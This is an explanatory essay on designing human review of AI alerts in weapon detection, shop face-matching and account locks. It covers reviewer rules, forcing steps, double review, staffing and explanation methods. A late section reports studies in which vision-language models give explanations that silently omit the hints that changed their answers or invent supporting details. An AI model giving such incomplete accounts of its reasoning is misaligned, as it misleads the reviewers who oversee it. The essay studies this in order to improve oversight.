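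The Kenwood case, by contrast, might make human review look less reliable than it is. Baltimore County's reviewers have presumably cancelled thousands of false alerts without incident, and one armed response in three years could be consistent with a fairly reliable process. A county councilman said that officials had shown him examples in which Omnilert helped prevent bad outcomes, but nobody has published a count of those, or of real guns that reviewers dismissed. Guns that the software fails to detect are even harder to count. Omnilert missed a hidden gun before a fatal shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025, and no reviewer could have corrected that because there was no alert to review.

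The FTC chose its examples to win a case, but its totals come from Rite Aid's own data. Two-thirds of the outcomes are missing, so the true share of false matches could have been much higher or lower than the recorded share, depending on which alerts employees resolved.

The Foodstuffs inquiry is the best basis for estimating how often staff wrongly approach people, because it covered every alert over a fixed period and not just those that led to complaints. But it involved only one company with 25 stores, and staff knew the Privacy Commissioner was examining their procedure. A shop that copies the two-person rule without that scrutiny should expect more than one wrong approach per 190 alerts until its own records show otherwise.

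## Designing a review step that catches errors

The reviewers in these cases lacked different things. Rite Aid's employees had blurry photographs and often no names, and Kenwood's reviewers couldn't stop a principal from reporting an alert they had cancelled. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out four conditions that a person who oversees an AI system has to meet:

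- *Causal power*: they can change what happens. A "cancel" button that doesn't stop the police call gives them none.
- *Epistemic access*: they know enough about the situation, the risks and their options.
- *Self-control*: they can make a decision and carry it out, which exhaustion or boredom may prevent.
- *Fitting intentions*: they want to reduce the risk, and no competing goal outweighs that.

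These conditions define effectiveness but don't specify how much training or video is enough. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, and a guard at an office door needs less of everything than someone who can summon armed police. A designer can still check each choice below against the conditions.

### Who may confirm, cancel and reopen

A site should name who may confirm an alert, who may cancel it and who may reopen it. Most sites probably overlook reopening. Kenwood's principal missed the cancellation and in effect reopened the alert by passing it on.

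A workable rule lets any reviewer on duty cancel an alert, but only a shift supervisor can reopen it, and only with evidence the reviewers didn't have. The rule applies only to the software's alerts, so a teacher who has seen a gun should still call the police at once.

The software should also assign each alert to one named reviewer. When Gaube and colleagues applied their oversight template to hiring, they found a risk of diffused responsibility between two designated overseers. The same could happen in a control room where four people share a queue and each assumes somebody else has opened the alert.

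### Evidence that the score doesn't contain

A reviewer who sees only the picture the software scored may make the results worse. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, an overview by researchers, reports that when an AI system is more accurate than a person, the two together often do worse than the AI alone. Studies have found this in baggage screening and face matching.

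The Western Australian police trial produced 292 alerts, nine of them wrong. Reviewers with the error rates that Edakoth and colleagues measured on hard pairs of faces would have cancelled about seven of the nine wrong matches, but also about 93 of the 283 correct ones. Real alerts include easier pairs, so this calculation overstates how many mistakes reviewers would make, but a second look at the same two photographs is still a weak safeguard.

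Reviewers therefore need other evidence. For a weapon alert, this could be live video, footage from the seconds before the alert, a second camera angle and a phone line to the front desk. For a watchlist match, it could be the record of the original incident. For a locked account, it could be a call to the owner's registered number.

The wording of the alert matters too. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* describes a web experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts chose between medical and police help for people in mental health crises. Their choices were unbiased without AI advice. When a biased system recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When the system gave a descriptive flag instead, their decisions stayed unbiased. A weapon alert could likewise show "dark object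 in right hand" and leave out "send police". This change would take almost no effort, although nobody in the experiment was handling a real emergency.

### Judging before seeing the verdict

A *cognitive forcing function* is a step that makes people think about a case before they accept an answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such steps with 199 online participants. Each participant looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75% of the time.

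Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation straight away. Others either answered first and could revise their answer after seeing the suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or clicked a button to see it. The researchers found no significant differences between these three steps and analysed them as one category. The table covers the questions on which the AI picked the wrong ingredient.

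| Help from the AI | Followed its wrong answer | Picked the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Immediate suggestion | 64% | 8% |
| Suggestion with a forcing step | 48% | 27% |

The forcing steps recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to bad advice. They also brought no gain across all questions, where participants picked the right ingredient 57% of the time with a forcing step and 56% without. Those averages imply that people with a forcing step did slightly worse when the AI was right (roughly 67% against 72%). The steps didn't significantly reduce how often people followed wrong advice for the complete answer, which included both the ingredient and its replacement.

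Participants rated the system as more complex when it included a forcing step. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the steps that most reduce over-reliance are often the ones people find frustrating or cumbersome. Reviewers' preferences are a poor basis for choosing a design, because in the meal experiment the people who liked and trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong.

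Later results are mixed. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, lists forcing steps and second opinions among the methods with positive effects. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports a trial in which a chat assistant tried to steer the choices of 150 people. A well-timed warning cut compliance with the assistant from 71.7% to 53.7%. When people also had to write a reply to the warning, the researchers detected no benefit over having no warning. Each group had only 30 people, so the trial could have missed a modest effect. *AI Watchdog* also cites a 2026 study by Vejandla and colleagues in which forcing steps failed to correct the influence of biased AI on decisions about mental health emergencies.

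Judging first doesn't seem to teach people much either. In *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), 552 American adults practised checking health claims, some seeing the evidence before the AI's answer and others after it. About eight days later, those who had seen the evidence first were no better than the others at judging new claims without AI, and possibly slightly worse. Because the AI's answers were always correct, the study couldn't test whether people catch errors.

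The order seems to matter. *First Impressions* (2026) found that AI summaries of product reviews influenced people's ratings more when they came before the reviews than after. But Hua and colleagues' participants judged each pair of faces before seeing the aid's answer, and those who had been guessing still switched to the aid's wrong answer a third of the time.

Reviewers know that the software flagged everything in an alert queue, so its verdict is hard to hide. The screen can still withhold the score, and any box around the object, until the reviewer has chosen "weapon", "no weapon" or "can't tell". That takes a second or two and is probably worth trying for weapon alerts. A compulsory 30-second wait would suit an account review but would be too long for a possible shooting.

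### When nobody answers

Every alert needs a default action in case no reviewer responds in time. The earlier armed-response example assumed a cost of 200 for a miss and 10 for a false response. With 8.7% of alerts real, ignoring an unanswered alert costs 17.4 on average, while sending police costs 9.1. The default should therefore be to send police, unless the organisation sets the cost of a false response above about 19.

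Neither default is attractive, so if the first reviewer doesn't answer within perhaps 15 seconds, the software should first pass the alert to a second reviewer. If that person doesn't answer either, the site could call the police and tell them that nobody has reviewed the alert. The site should count these cases separately from confirmed alerts. If they make up more than a small share of alerts, the site has a staffing problem.

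For a shop watchlist, an unanswered alert should simply expire, perhaps after two minutes instead of the hour that Sainsbury's allowed.

### Making a cancellation reach everyone

At Kenwood, 15 people received the alert. If each recipient has a 95% chance of noticing a cancellation, independently of the others, the chance that all 15 notice it is 0.95^15, or about 46%. With three recipients, it is about 86%. Shortening the list is therefore the easiest improvement, and everyone left on it should have a task when an alert arrives.

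Recipients should also open one shared live record instead of receiving copies. When a reviewer cancels an alert, the word "cancelled", the time and the reviewer's name should cover the picture on every screen. Because nobody can prevent screenshots, the software can print "not confirmed" across the image until a reviewer confirms the alert. If the police already have the alert, a reviewer should phone the dispatcher and stay on the line until the dispatcher repeats the cancellation and passes it to the officers. A site can rehearse this with a drill alert, timing how long the last recipient takes to acknowledge the cancellation.

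### Someone on the spot for the person refused

After the shop made Warren Rajah leave, he had to send Facewatch his passport to establish that he wasn't on its list. An employee in the aisle was best placed to correct that mistake when it happened.

A refused person should be able to reach an employee who can reverse the refusal without asking a manager. That employee should take the person aside, explain that a computer flagged them and may be wrong, and check something other than the match. At a work gate, this could mean checking a badge and calling the site office. In a shop, someone who hasn't yet given an opinion could review the alert and make a fresh comparison. If the employee still can't tell, the shop should let the person in, since one visit by a banned shopper usually does less harm than expelling an innocent one. The employee should then record the mistake so that the person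 isn't flagged again at the next camera.

For a locked account, the equivalent is a telephone line staffed whenever the software can impose a lock, including Friday night. An intruder can call that line too, so staff should call back on a number the owner registered earlier. The case for an on-the-spot remedy rests on incidents like Rajah's and on the cost rule, which are less convincing than quantitative trials would be.

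### Adding a second reviewer

Suppose 1,000 false and 95 true alerts reach the reviewers, as in the million-event example, and each reviewer confirms 10% of false alerts and 95% of true ones. If two reviewers judge independently and both must confirm an alert, 10 false alerts (1,000 × 0.1 × 0.1) and about 86 true ones (95 × 0.95 × 0.95) get through. If the second reviewer copies the first, the result is the same as with one reviewer.

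| Rule | False alerts passed | True alerts passed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 100 | 90 | 47% |
| Both must confirm, second copies first | 100 | 90 | 47% |
| Both must confirm, independently | 10 | 86 | 90% |
| Either can confirm, independently | 190 | 95 | 33% |
| A third reviewer settles disagreements | 28 | 94 | 77% |

Requiring two confirmations doesn't always help, even when the reviewers are independent. With the costs for an armed response, the second reviewer prevents 90 false responses, saving 900, but wrongly cancels four or five more true alerts, which costs about 900. If a false response costs 50 instead of 10, the second reviewer saves about 3,600 overall. Two confirmations make most sense for shop watchlists, where a miss usually does little harm compared with a wrongful accusation.

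Having a third person settle disagreements works better in this example. That person would review 189 of the 1,095 alerts, and the total cost would fall from about 3,500 with one reviewer to about 2,100, ignoring the extra delay on disputed alerts. Breast screening in the United Kingdom works this way. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* reports that adding arbitration to double reading reduces the number of women recalled for further tests, with little loss in cancers detected. When the second reader can add recalls without arbitration, both recalls and detected cancers increase. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, which covers 99,013 mammograms, second readers recalled another 612 women, 82 of whom had cancer.

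These figures optimistically assume that the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, but two careful people can fall for the same lookalike. If 50 of the 1,000 false alerts would fool any reviewer, and each reviewer still passes 100 in total, about 53 get past both instead of 10. Giving the second reviewer different evidence, such as live video instead of the still, would help with these cases, but hiding the first reviewer's answer would not.

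Hiding the first reviewer's decision from the second reduces copying. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) analysed the screening of 1,119,191 women in England. At a woman's first screening, if the first reader wanted to recall her, the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time when able to see that decision and 69.8% when it was hidden. Of the women recalled, 22.1% had cancer where the second reader was blinded and 20.6% where not. Part of the difference between the blinded and unblinded results may come from the screening centres, because first readers also recalled fewer women when the second reader was blinded, even though they made their decisions before the second reader did.

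Hospital drug checks show how a two-person rule can stop providing an independent second check. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses to children. The systematic review *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* reports from this research that nurses carried out over 90% of the required double-checks, but that only about 1% of checks were fully independent. In most, the second nurse already knew the first one's answer. These checks did not reduce errors compared with a single check, although Westbrook and colleagues found that a double-check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

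*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an observational study of children's wards, attributes such checks partly to a lack of people and time. Some nurses also saw no point in rechecking a familiar dose that hadn't changed for days. Guards who see the same regular customer flagged every morning may well feel the same. A site that wants two independent checks should have the software hide the first reviewer's answer until the second has submitted theirs, because telling reviewers to work independently probably won't be enough.

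### Training, feedback and test images

Short training courses are the most common remedy and one of the weakest. Towler, Kemp and colleagues (2019), in *Do Professional Facial Image Comparison Training Courses Work?*, found little evidence that courses of an hour or half a day made people better at comparing faces, though 93% of trainees believed they had improved. A three-day course produced small gains that varied between tests. So Rite Aid's policy of one or two hours of training would probably have achieved little even if it had covered face comparison.

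Lessons about bias have also had mixed results. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial in which mental health professionals who learned about typical errors made fewer of them in written cases, and another study in which training in forcing strategies didn't reduce medical students' diagnostic errors. Sterz and colleagues suggest showing trainees actual mistakes the system has made, which is more specific than teaching them about automation bias in general. For a gun detector, that would mean showing them a few hundred of the site's own false alarms, triggered by objects such as umbrellas, phones and drill rifles.

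Feedback has better support, at least in the laboratory. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways to stop people from missing rare items in simulated baggage. Most failed, but brief retraining sessions worked. During the sessions, the items were common and people learned after each image whether they had been right. Afterwards, they stayed more willing to report an item, even when items became rare again and the feedback stopped.

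Airports do something similar during live work. In *threat image projection*, software occasionally inserts a picture of a gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag, then tells the screener that it was a test and whether they caught it. Screeners therefore see threats more often than they otherwise would, and they get feedback, which is almost never available for real bags. Real weapons are so rare that it's difficult to show that this improves their detection, and screeners may learn to recognise the test images.

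A monitoring centre could insert test alerts that show guns into a stream of mostly false weapon alerts, and known mismatches into a stream of mostly correct face matches. It would have to ensure that a test alert can never reach the police, even after a reviewer confirms it. If 8.7% of 1,095 weapon alerts show a gun, adding 100 test alerts with guns would raise that share to about 16% and give reviewers 9% more alerts to check.

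Rotating reviewers helps limit fatigue. EU aviation security rules normally limit screeners to 20 minutes of continuous image viewing, followed by at least ten minutes away from the images. *Time on Task and Task Load in Visual Inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) compared 22 airport screeners who worked for up to an hour with 19 who kept to 20 minutes. Detection stayed stable under low and average workloads, but under high workloads screeners sped up and missed more as time went on. A quiet control room may therefore not need a strict 20-minute limit, but a busy one should rotate its reviewers or shorten their queue.

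### Enough reviewers for the busiest hour

The minimum number of reviewers is the number of alerts per hour multiplied by the minutes per review, divided by 60. With 30 alerts an hour and 1.5 minutes each, the work fills 45 minutes, so one reviewer appears to be enough. But alerts don't arrive evenly. If they arrive at random and reviews vary in length, standard queueing formulas give these average waits before a review begins:

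| Alerts per hour | Reviewers | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 4.5 minutes |
| 30 | 2 | 15 seconds |
| 60 | 1 | keeps growing |
| 60 | 2 | 1.9 minutes |
| 60 | 3 | 14 seconds |

A school might get 60 alerts an hour when lessons end and students take out phones and umbrellas. One reviewer can handle 40 an hour, so the backlog grows by 20, and an alert that arrives at the end of that hour waits half an hour. A review that late is nearly worthless for a weapon alert, even though one reviewer seemed to be enough at noon. The site should plan for the busiest hour and count only reviewers who are at the screen, excluding those on breaks or on the phone.

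Remedies for over-reliance also add to the workload. A 30-second wait before each verdict would raise the review time to two minutes, and 30 alerts would then fill the reviewer's hour. Having two people review every alert doubles the work.

A long queue changes reviewers' judgements as well as delaying them. Rosbach and colleagues found that pathologists working under a time limit gave the AI's estimate more weight (0.48, up from 0.41) and their own first estimate less (0.50, down from 0.57). Hurried reviewers may therefore drift towards copying the software when it is producing the most false alerts.

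A site can prepare for peaks by merging alerts about the same object from several cameras, reviewing possible weapons first, and arranging for another centre to take the overflow. It can also raise the threshold at busy times, but it will then miss more real threats, so somebody should decide this in advance. AESIA (2025), the Spanish AI agency, advises in its non-binding guide to Article 14 that the less oversight people can exercise over a system, the more verification and governance it needs elsewhere. For a school that can't afford a third reviewer at the end of the day, this might mean fixing the camera that produces half its alerts.

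### When an override draws blame

A reviewer with a working "cancel" button, good video and plenty of time may still confirm a doubtful alert because cancelling it is riskier for them personally. Sterz and colleagues point out that people who must file a report after overriding a system may not override it if they fear they couldn't justify doing so. The reporting requirement defeats the condition of fitting intentions, even though it looks like accountability, because the reviewer now wants to avoid the report.

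Fear of being blamed for a missed threat could greatly increase the number of alerts that reviewers pass to police. Suppose they pass half of the false alerts instead of 10%, and 99% of the true ones instead of 95%. Of the 1,095 alerts, 500 false and 94 true ones would then reach police. Police would respond to five times as many false alarms to reach four more real threats. Blaming reviewers for needless police calls would push them to pass fewer alerts.

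Other motives can distort a review even when no one is threatened with punishment. Gaube and colleagues warn of productivity targets that reward rapid acceptance of the AI's outputs. A shop manager whose bonus depends on theft figures has a reason to believe a match. Some reviewers may also override correct outputs to feel useful, which In-Mind's overview considers an important reason why people make good advice worse. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and job-design research, argues that satisfying, motivating work could make reviewers more likely to have good intentions, though it may not stop someone with conflicting interests.

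The most direct fix is to make confirming and cancelling an alert equally easy to record and equally open to question. The software could ask for one short reason for either decision, and supervisors could examine samples of both. They should judge each decision by the evidence the reviewer had at the time, since even a good reviewer in the example cancels about five real threats out of 95. An organisation that can't accept that number should change the evidence reviewers receive, the staffing or the rule for confirming alerts, because punishing the reviewer on duty will mainly teach the others to press "confirm".

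## Explaining an alert or a refusal to the person who must judge it

A reviewer deciding whether a boy is holding a gun needs information about the boy, but most explanation methods describe the software's behaviour, such as which pixels, inputs or past examples led to the alert's score. A detector may give a phone a gun score of 0.93 because of the phone's dark colour and the angle of the hand. An explanation that reports these reasons is *faithful*, meaning that it reflects what drove the output, even though the detector is wrong.

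Engineers need faithful explanations to repair a system, but an operator with 15 seconds to decide mainly needs a quick way to find out whether the output is wrong. Several popular explanation methods don't provide one.

### The picture beside the reference photo

The simplest display needs no explanation algorithm. For a weapon alert, it shows a close-up and a view of the whole scene. For a face match, it shows the camera image next to the watchlist photo, and for a login, the record of the time, device and account. An operator can use these to reach their own finding and defend it later, for example that the object is a phone because its screen lights up two frames later. The display doesn't show why the software raised the alert. Two matching photos also can't show that the person belongs on the list, as the false accusation against Byron Long at B&M demonstrated.

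People can also use details that the software may ignore. Edakoth and colleagues mention scars, marks and tattoos, and cite research in which untrained people compared faces more accurately after being told to look at particular features. A screen could therefore show both faces at the same size and prompt the reviewer to compare the ears, the hairline and any scars. Trained facial examiners compare faces feature by feature, but a thorough comparison takes longer than most shops would allow.

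The software's choice of picture can mislead the reviewer. If it sends the highest-scoring frame, the reviewer sees the most gun-like view of an object that the camera may have filmed from 50 angles. Including a few seconds of video from before and after that frame would be a simple way to correct for this.

Ziadeh and Knoche report that people who know their field well rely less on explanations of individual outputs, because they can often decide from the raw data. They benefit more from information about how the system works overall. Experienced control room operators, for example, might use a list of the objects that the detector most often mistakes for guns.

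### Confidence as a frequency

*Calibration* can convert an alert's raw score, which isn't itself a probability, into the chance that the alert is right. The vendor takes past alerts with known outcomes, groups them by score and calculates the share of correct alerts in each group. It then fits a curve through those shares and uses the curve to look up the confidence for each new alert. If the calibration is good, about 30% of the alerts shown with 30% confidence turn out to be right.

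Neural networks' confidence scores often need to be recalibrated. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, used a language model that gave accurate answers but poorly calibrated confidence scores, so they recalibrated the scores before showing them to anyone.

In the million-event example, calibrated confidence would average 8.7% across all alerts, even if the raw scores were high. Reviewers can use such a figure to decide which alerts to open first or whether to send one to a second reviewer, but it can't justify a search, because it describes a group of alerts and not what a particular person is holding.

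The figure also doesn't transfer well between sites, because it depends on the base rate. A school that has never had a real gun on camera has no true alerts to calibrate with, so it relies on the vendor's figures from elsewhere and should ask where they come from.

### One refused login

An employee, or someone who has her password, tries to log in at 02:40 from a laptop that the company's system doesn't recognise. The system refuses any login with a risk score above 0.50. The numbers in this example are invented.

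| | Usual hour | Unusual hour |
|---|---|---|
| Known device | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Unknown device | 0.40 | 0.90 |

The raw record lists the time, the laptop and a correct password, but it doesn't show the operator which of them caused the refusal.

*Feature attribution* divides the score among the inputs that produced it. The Shapley method, which comes from game theory, adds the inputs one at a time in every possible order and averages how much each one raises the score.

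- If the hour comes first, it raises the score from 0.10 to 0.20, and the device then raises it to 0.90. The hour gets 0.10 and the device 0.70.
- If the device comes first, it raises the score from 0.10 to 0.40, and the hour then raises it to 0.90. The device gets 0.30 and the hour 0.50.

The averages are 0.30 for the hour and 0.50 for the device. They add up to 0.80, the full rise from 0.10 to 0.90.

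The arithmetic is correct, but an operator might subtract the hour's 0.30 from 0.90, get 0.60, and wrongly conclude that the system would have refused this laptop at any time of day. The same laptop at a usual hour scores 0.40 and gets in. On its own, the hour adds 0.10 and the device 0.30, so the remaining 0.40 of the 0.80 comes from the combination. The Shapley method splits that 0.40 equally between the two inputs, so an operator who sees only the two totals can't tell that the combination added anything.

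The attribution also depends on the starting point. Suppose the employee is a consultant who always works on borrowed machines. Her normal login is from an unknown device at a usual hour, with a score of 0.40. Measured from there, the hour accounts for the whole rise of 0.50 and the device for none of it. Both attributions are correct, but they would lead the operator to investigate different things. A real system may have 20 inputs instead of two, which makes over a million combinations, so software usually approximates the values.

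A *counterfactual explanation* avoids the subtraction mistake. The software searches for small changes that would bring the score down to 0.50 or below. Here, a known device would have lowered the score to 0.20 and a usual hour would have lowered it to 0.40, so either change alone would have let the user in. The operator should see both, because a screen that mentioned only the device would make the hour look irrelevant. With 20 inputs there may be dozens of such changes, and somebody has to choose which to display.

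The two counterfactuals also expose a weakness in the rule, because a thief who waits until nine in the morning gets in with a score of 0.40. They show the refused employee, who may have a legal right to an explanation, something she can change, but they don't show whether she is the person at the laptop. Ziadeh and Knoche found that studies of counterfactuals disagree. In some, people felt better informed, trusted the system more and spent longer on the recommendation, while in another, the counterfactuals only added mental effort. More trust is a doubtful benefit if the output is wrong.

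*Similar past cases* come closest to showing the operator how likely an intruder is. The software measures how similar earlier logins are to this one and lists the closest, with their outcomes. Suppose 40 earlier refusals involved both an unknown device and an unusual hour, and 34 of those people turned out to be the real owners. The chance of an intruder is then around 15%, despite the score of 0.90. With only 40 cases, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 29%. An immediate lock may still be right at 15%, but the operator should start by expecting an innocent explanation, such as a new laptop and a business trip.

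This method fails if the outcomes are missing or the measure of similarity is poor. For example, if a weapon detector mistakes a phone for a pistol, software that uses the detector's own internal features to find similar pictures will probably retrieve pictures of pistols. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on fact-checking in which examples and feature attributions did little to help people judge claims, but could lead them to rely on AI advice that was demonstrably wrong.

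### Heat maps over an image

A *heat map*, or saliency map, colours the parts of a picture that most affected the score. The simplest kind shows the gradient ∂*S*/∂*x*, which is how much the score *S*(*x*) for a picture *x* would change if each pixel changed slightly. A variant called Guided Backprop discards negative values as it works backwards through the network, which gives a cleaner map. GradCAM works with coarse regions in one of the network's last layers. Other methods cover part of the picture, score it again and record how much the score changed.

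A face match involves two pictures, so *Towards Visual Saliency Explanations of Face Verification* (2023) proposes a map for each that marks the regions that count as similar when the software declares a match and as dissimilar when it doesn't. *Towards A Comprehensive Visual Saliency Explanation Framework for AI-based Face Recognition Systems* (2024) describes how the software can produce maps for each of the top candidates in a watchlist search. *Found in Translation* (2025) shows an example for a pair with a score of 0.94, where the map marks the eyes as dissimilar and the rest of the face as similar. A table next to it lists how much each feature contributed.

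A guard would have trouble using that example. The map doesn't show whether the eyes differ because of the lighting or because they belong to another man, so the guard has to compare them anyway. These maps also miss features that aren't local. *Explainable Model-Agnostic Similarity and Confidence in Face Verification* (2022) states that its method can't reveal similarities in skin colour or the shape of the face, which could plausibly cause a false match between two strangers.

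Heat maps are more useful when they highlight an implausible part of the image. If the heat map for a weapon alert is brightest on a poster behind a boy, the reviewer has good reason to doubt the alert. A bright area on his hand would add little to the box the detector has already drawn there.

Some maps are also slow to produce. *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification* (2025) reports that the xFace method has to run the face-matching network 2,260 times for each map. If the runs took ten milliseconds each and were done one after another, a map would take about 23 seconds.

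### Maps that barely depend on the model

A heat map can look convincing without reflecting anything the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. The scrambled network could no longer recognise anything, so a map that reflected its learning should have changed completely.

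Plain gradient maps and GradCAM maps did change when the researchers scrambled the network, but Guided Backprop maps, and maps combining Guided Backprop with GradCAM, stayed almost the same however much of it they scrambled. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without a trained model. A guard shown one would see a crisp outline of a hand and an object, and might take it as a sign that the software had recognised a gun.

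Looking at the maps isn't enough to catch the problem. With a third group of methods, the outline of a bird in the test picture was still visible after the researchers randomised many layers, even though the values behind it had changed sign.

Later work has found complications with the randomisation test, but it does not show that visual inspection is reliable. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's result depends on the pictures used. Guided Backprop passed on composite pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the correct label. *Playing the network backward* (2026) still uses the test but leaves out one common measure of similarity, because features of the picture itself can keep that measure misleadingly high.

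Weapon-detection systems are more like object detectors than like the classifiers in the original test. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) tried four heat-map methods on three detectors and scored how much the maps changed after randomisation. A higher score meant more change. All four methods scored 7 with EfficientDet-D0 and 5 with SSD. With Faster R-CNN, the two methods based on Guided Backprop scored 1 and the other two scored 5. The researchers conclude that the detector matters more than the method, although the Faster R-CNN scores suggest that both matter. The ranking is tentative because they scored the maps by eye on only 15 detections, but a vendor can't cite a test on someone else's detector as evidence for its own.

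Better detectors won't necessarily solve this. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) reports that larger models don't reliably produce better maps. A map that passes the randomisation test may also be unfaithful, because it can respond to the weights and still highlight the wrong regions. Another common check is to delete the highlighted regions and measure how far the score falls. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, the results of such checks depend on choices such as what replaces the deleted pixels.

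### Reasons written by a model

A vision-language model, which takes pictures and text as input and produces text, can turn an alert into a sentence such as "The person is holding a dark, L-shaped object at waist height". *VerLM* (2026) presents a model that decides whether two photos show the same person and writes out its reasons. *Vision Language Model Fusion for Explainable Face Recognition* (2026) describes a system in which two models each write a score and a justification, and a third uses these to decide. This system was more accurate than the others in the comparison. The paper also predicts that the merged explanations will be more robust, but a prediction is weaker evidence than a test with reviewers.

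The model generates the explanation piece by piece from the picture and the instructions it was given. If a separate detector raised the alert, the explanation is a second opinion, because the model has no access to the calculation behind the detector's score. Even when one model produces both the verdict and the reasons, the reasons may leave out what led to the verdict.

Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What They Say*, measured how often a model's explanation leaves out a misleading hint that changed its answer. In one picture, the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly reported that an eight-sided shape was purple. After the researchers added marks that endorsed "red", it answered "red" and explained the answer without mentioning the marks. On 50 such pictures, all of which it had answered correctly without hints, the model gave the endorsed wrong answer 44 times,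 and 40 of those explanations left out the marks.

The model often mentioned a hint and still followed it. When the researchers added a misleading text hint as well, the model gave the wrong answer 49 times. Only six of those explanations mentioned neither hint, but 35 mentioned the text and not the marks. Asking the model to describe its evidence and acknowledge any hints eliminated the silent errors on a set of 40 pictures, but the model still got 39 of them wrong. A reviewer would be mistaken to treat a frank explanation as a sign of a correct answer.

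The size of the problem varies between models. Qwen3.5-9B, from a later generation, gave the suggested wrong answer on only eight of 48 pictures with marks, and on 24 of 48 with marks and text. The main experiments used small models and artificial hints, so the rates shouldn't be used to forecast how a commercial product will behave. But a green box around a suspected gun also suggests an answer, so a site that has a model describe its alerts should give the model the frame without the box.

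Other 2026 papers report related faults. *Beyond Generation*, on detecting fake faces, describes models that justify a verdict by pointing to a distortion that isn't in the image. *When to Call an Apple Red* finds that vision-language models, unlike people, don't follow the rules they state for their own judgements.

A reviewer can catch some invented details by looking at the picture, but often misses the plausible ones. In *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (2026), everyone rejected a description that invented a toy gun in a photo of a boy and a goose, but only 40% rejected one that called the boy's dummy a blue sweet. Describing a phone as a small black pistol is an error of the second kind, because the object exists but is misnamed.

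For account locks, a language model might summarise log entries instead of pictures. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) tested 11 model configurations that audited code using notes from an analysis tool, some of which were false. False assurances that a safety check existed cut the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False warnings that a check was missing never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models tended to look for the check and find it. If the same is true of security logs, the riskiest line in a summary is a reassuring one, such as "device registered in October". Telling the models to be careful didn't reliably help. Checking each note in a separate request recovered 12 points for one model, but the gain for a second model was smaller and not statistically significant.

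### Experiments with wrong advice

Even a faithful explanation may not help people reject wrong outputs. Bansal and colleagues recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive and to answer law school admission questions. They selected questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that copying it would help little. They also paid a bonus for high accuracy.

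On the beer reviews, people working alone got 82% right, and the AI got 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its calibrated confidence got 89%, and those who also saw the words behind the answer highlighted got 88%. No kind of explanation did significantly better on any task than showing just the answer and confidence.

The averages hide two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the law questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, because they accepted more of its advice either way. On the book reviews, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong, possibly because most people could easily spot its mistakes there.

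The researchers also tried highlighting evidence for the opposite answer when the AI's confidence was low. People then followed the low-confidence advice less often, but their final accuracy didn't significantly improve.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports a more encouraging result with mazes. Participants had to pick the true exit out of four, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze, and this route went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

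The drawn route made no notable difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares, but it clearly reduced over-reliance in mazes of 50 by 50. A written route ("left, up, right") did no better than no explanation. In one version, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody who saw it accepted a wrong exit, though only 15 people saw it. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they were paid 50 cents per correct maze instead of one cent.

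### When checking is cheaper than judging

The time needed to check the software's output explains much of the difference between these experiments. An explanation can reduce over-reliance if an operator using it can check the output in much less time than it would take to judge the case from scratch, and if the check fits into the time available.

Judging a review took about 17 seconds. Checking whether the highlighted words were representative would have meant reading most of the review anyway, so it would have taken nearly as much effort as judging the review without them. In a large maze, following a drawn route is far quicker than finding a way out unaided. The drawn route didn't help in a small maze because the maze was already easy to solve. The written route didn't help in a large maze because it took too much effort to check. The bonus made people more willing to make the effort.

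The check must also be able to show that the AI is wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues built their mazes to make errors visible. A route through a wall proves that the AI's reasoning is wrong, and an unbroken route to an exit proves that the exit is right. A heat map, a Shapley value or a few highlighted words can look just as reasonable for a wrong output as for a right one. They give the operator a reason to agree but no way to test it, so they tend to produce more agreement. Few security alerts come with anything as conclusive as the maze routes. The nearest equivalents are a call to the account owner's registered number, or the moment in a video when the supposed gun lights up.

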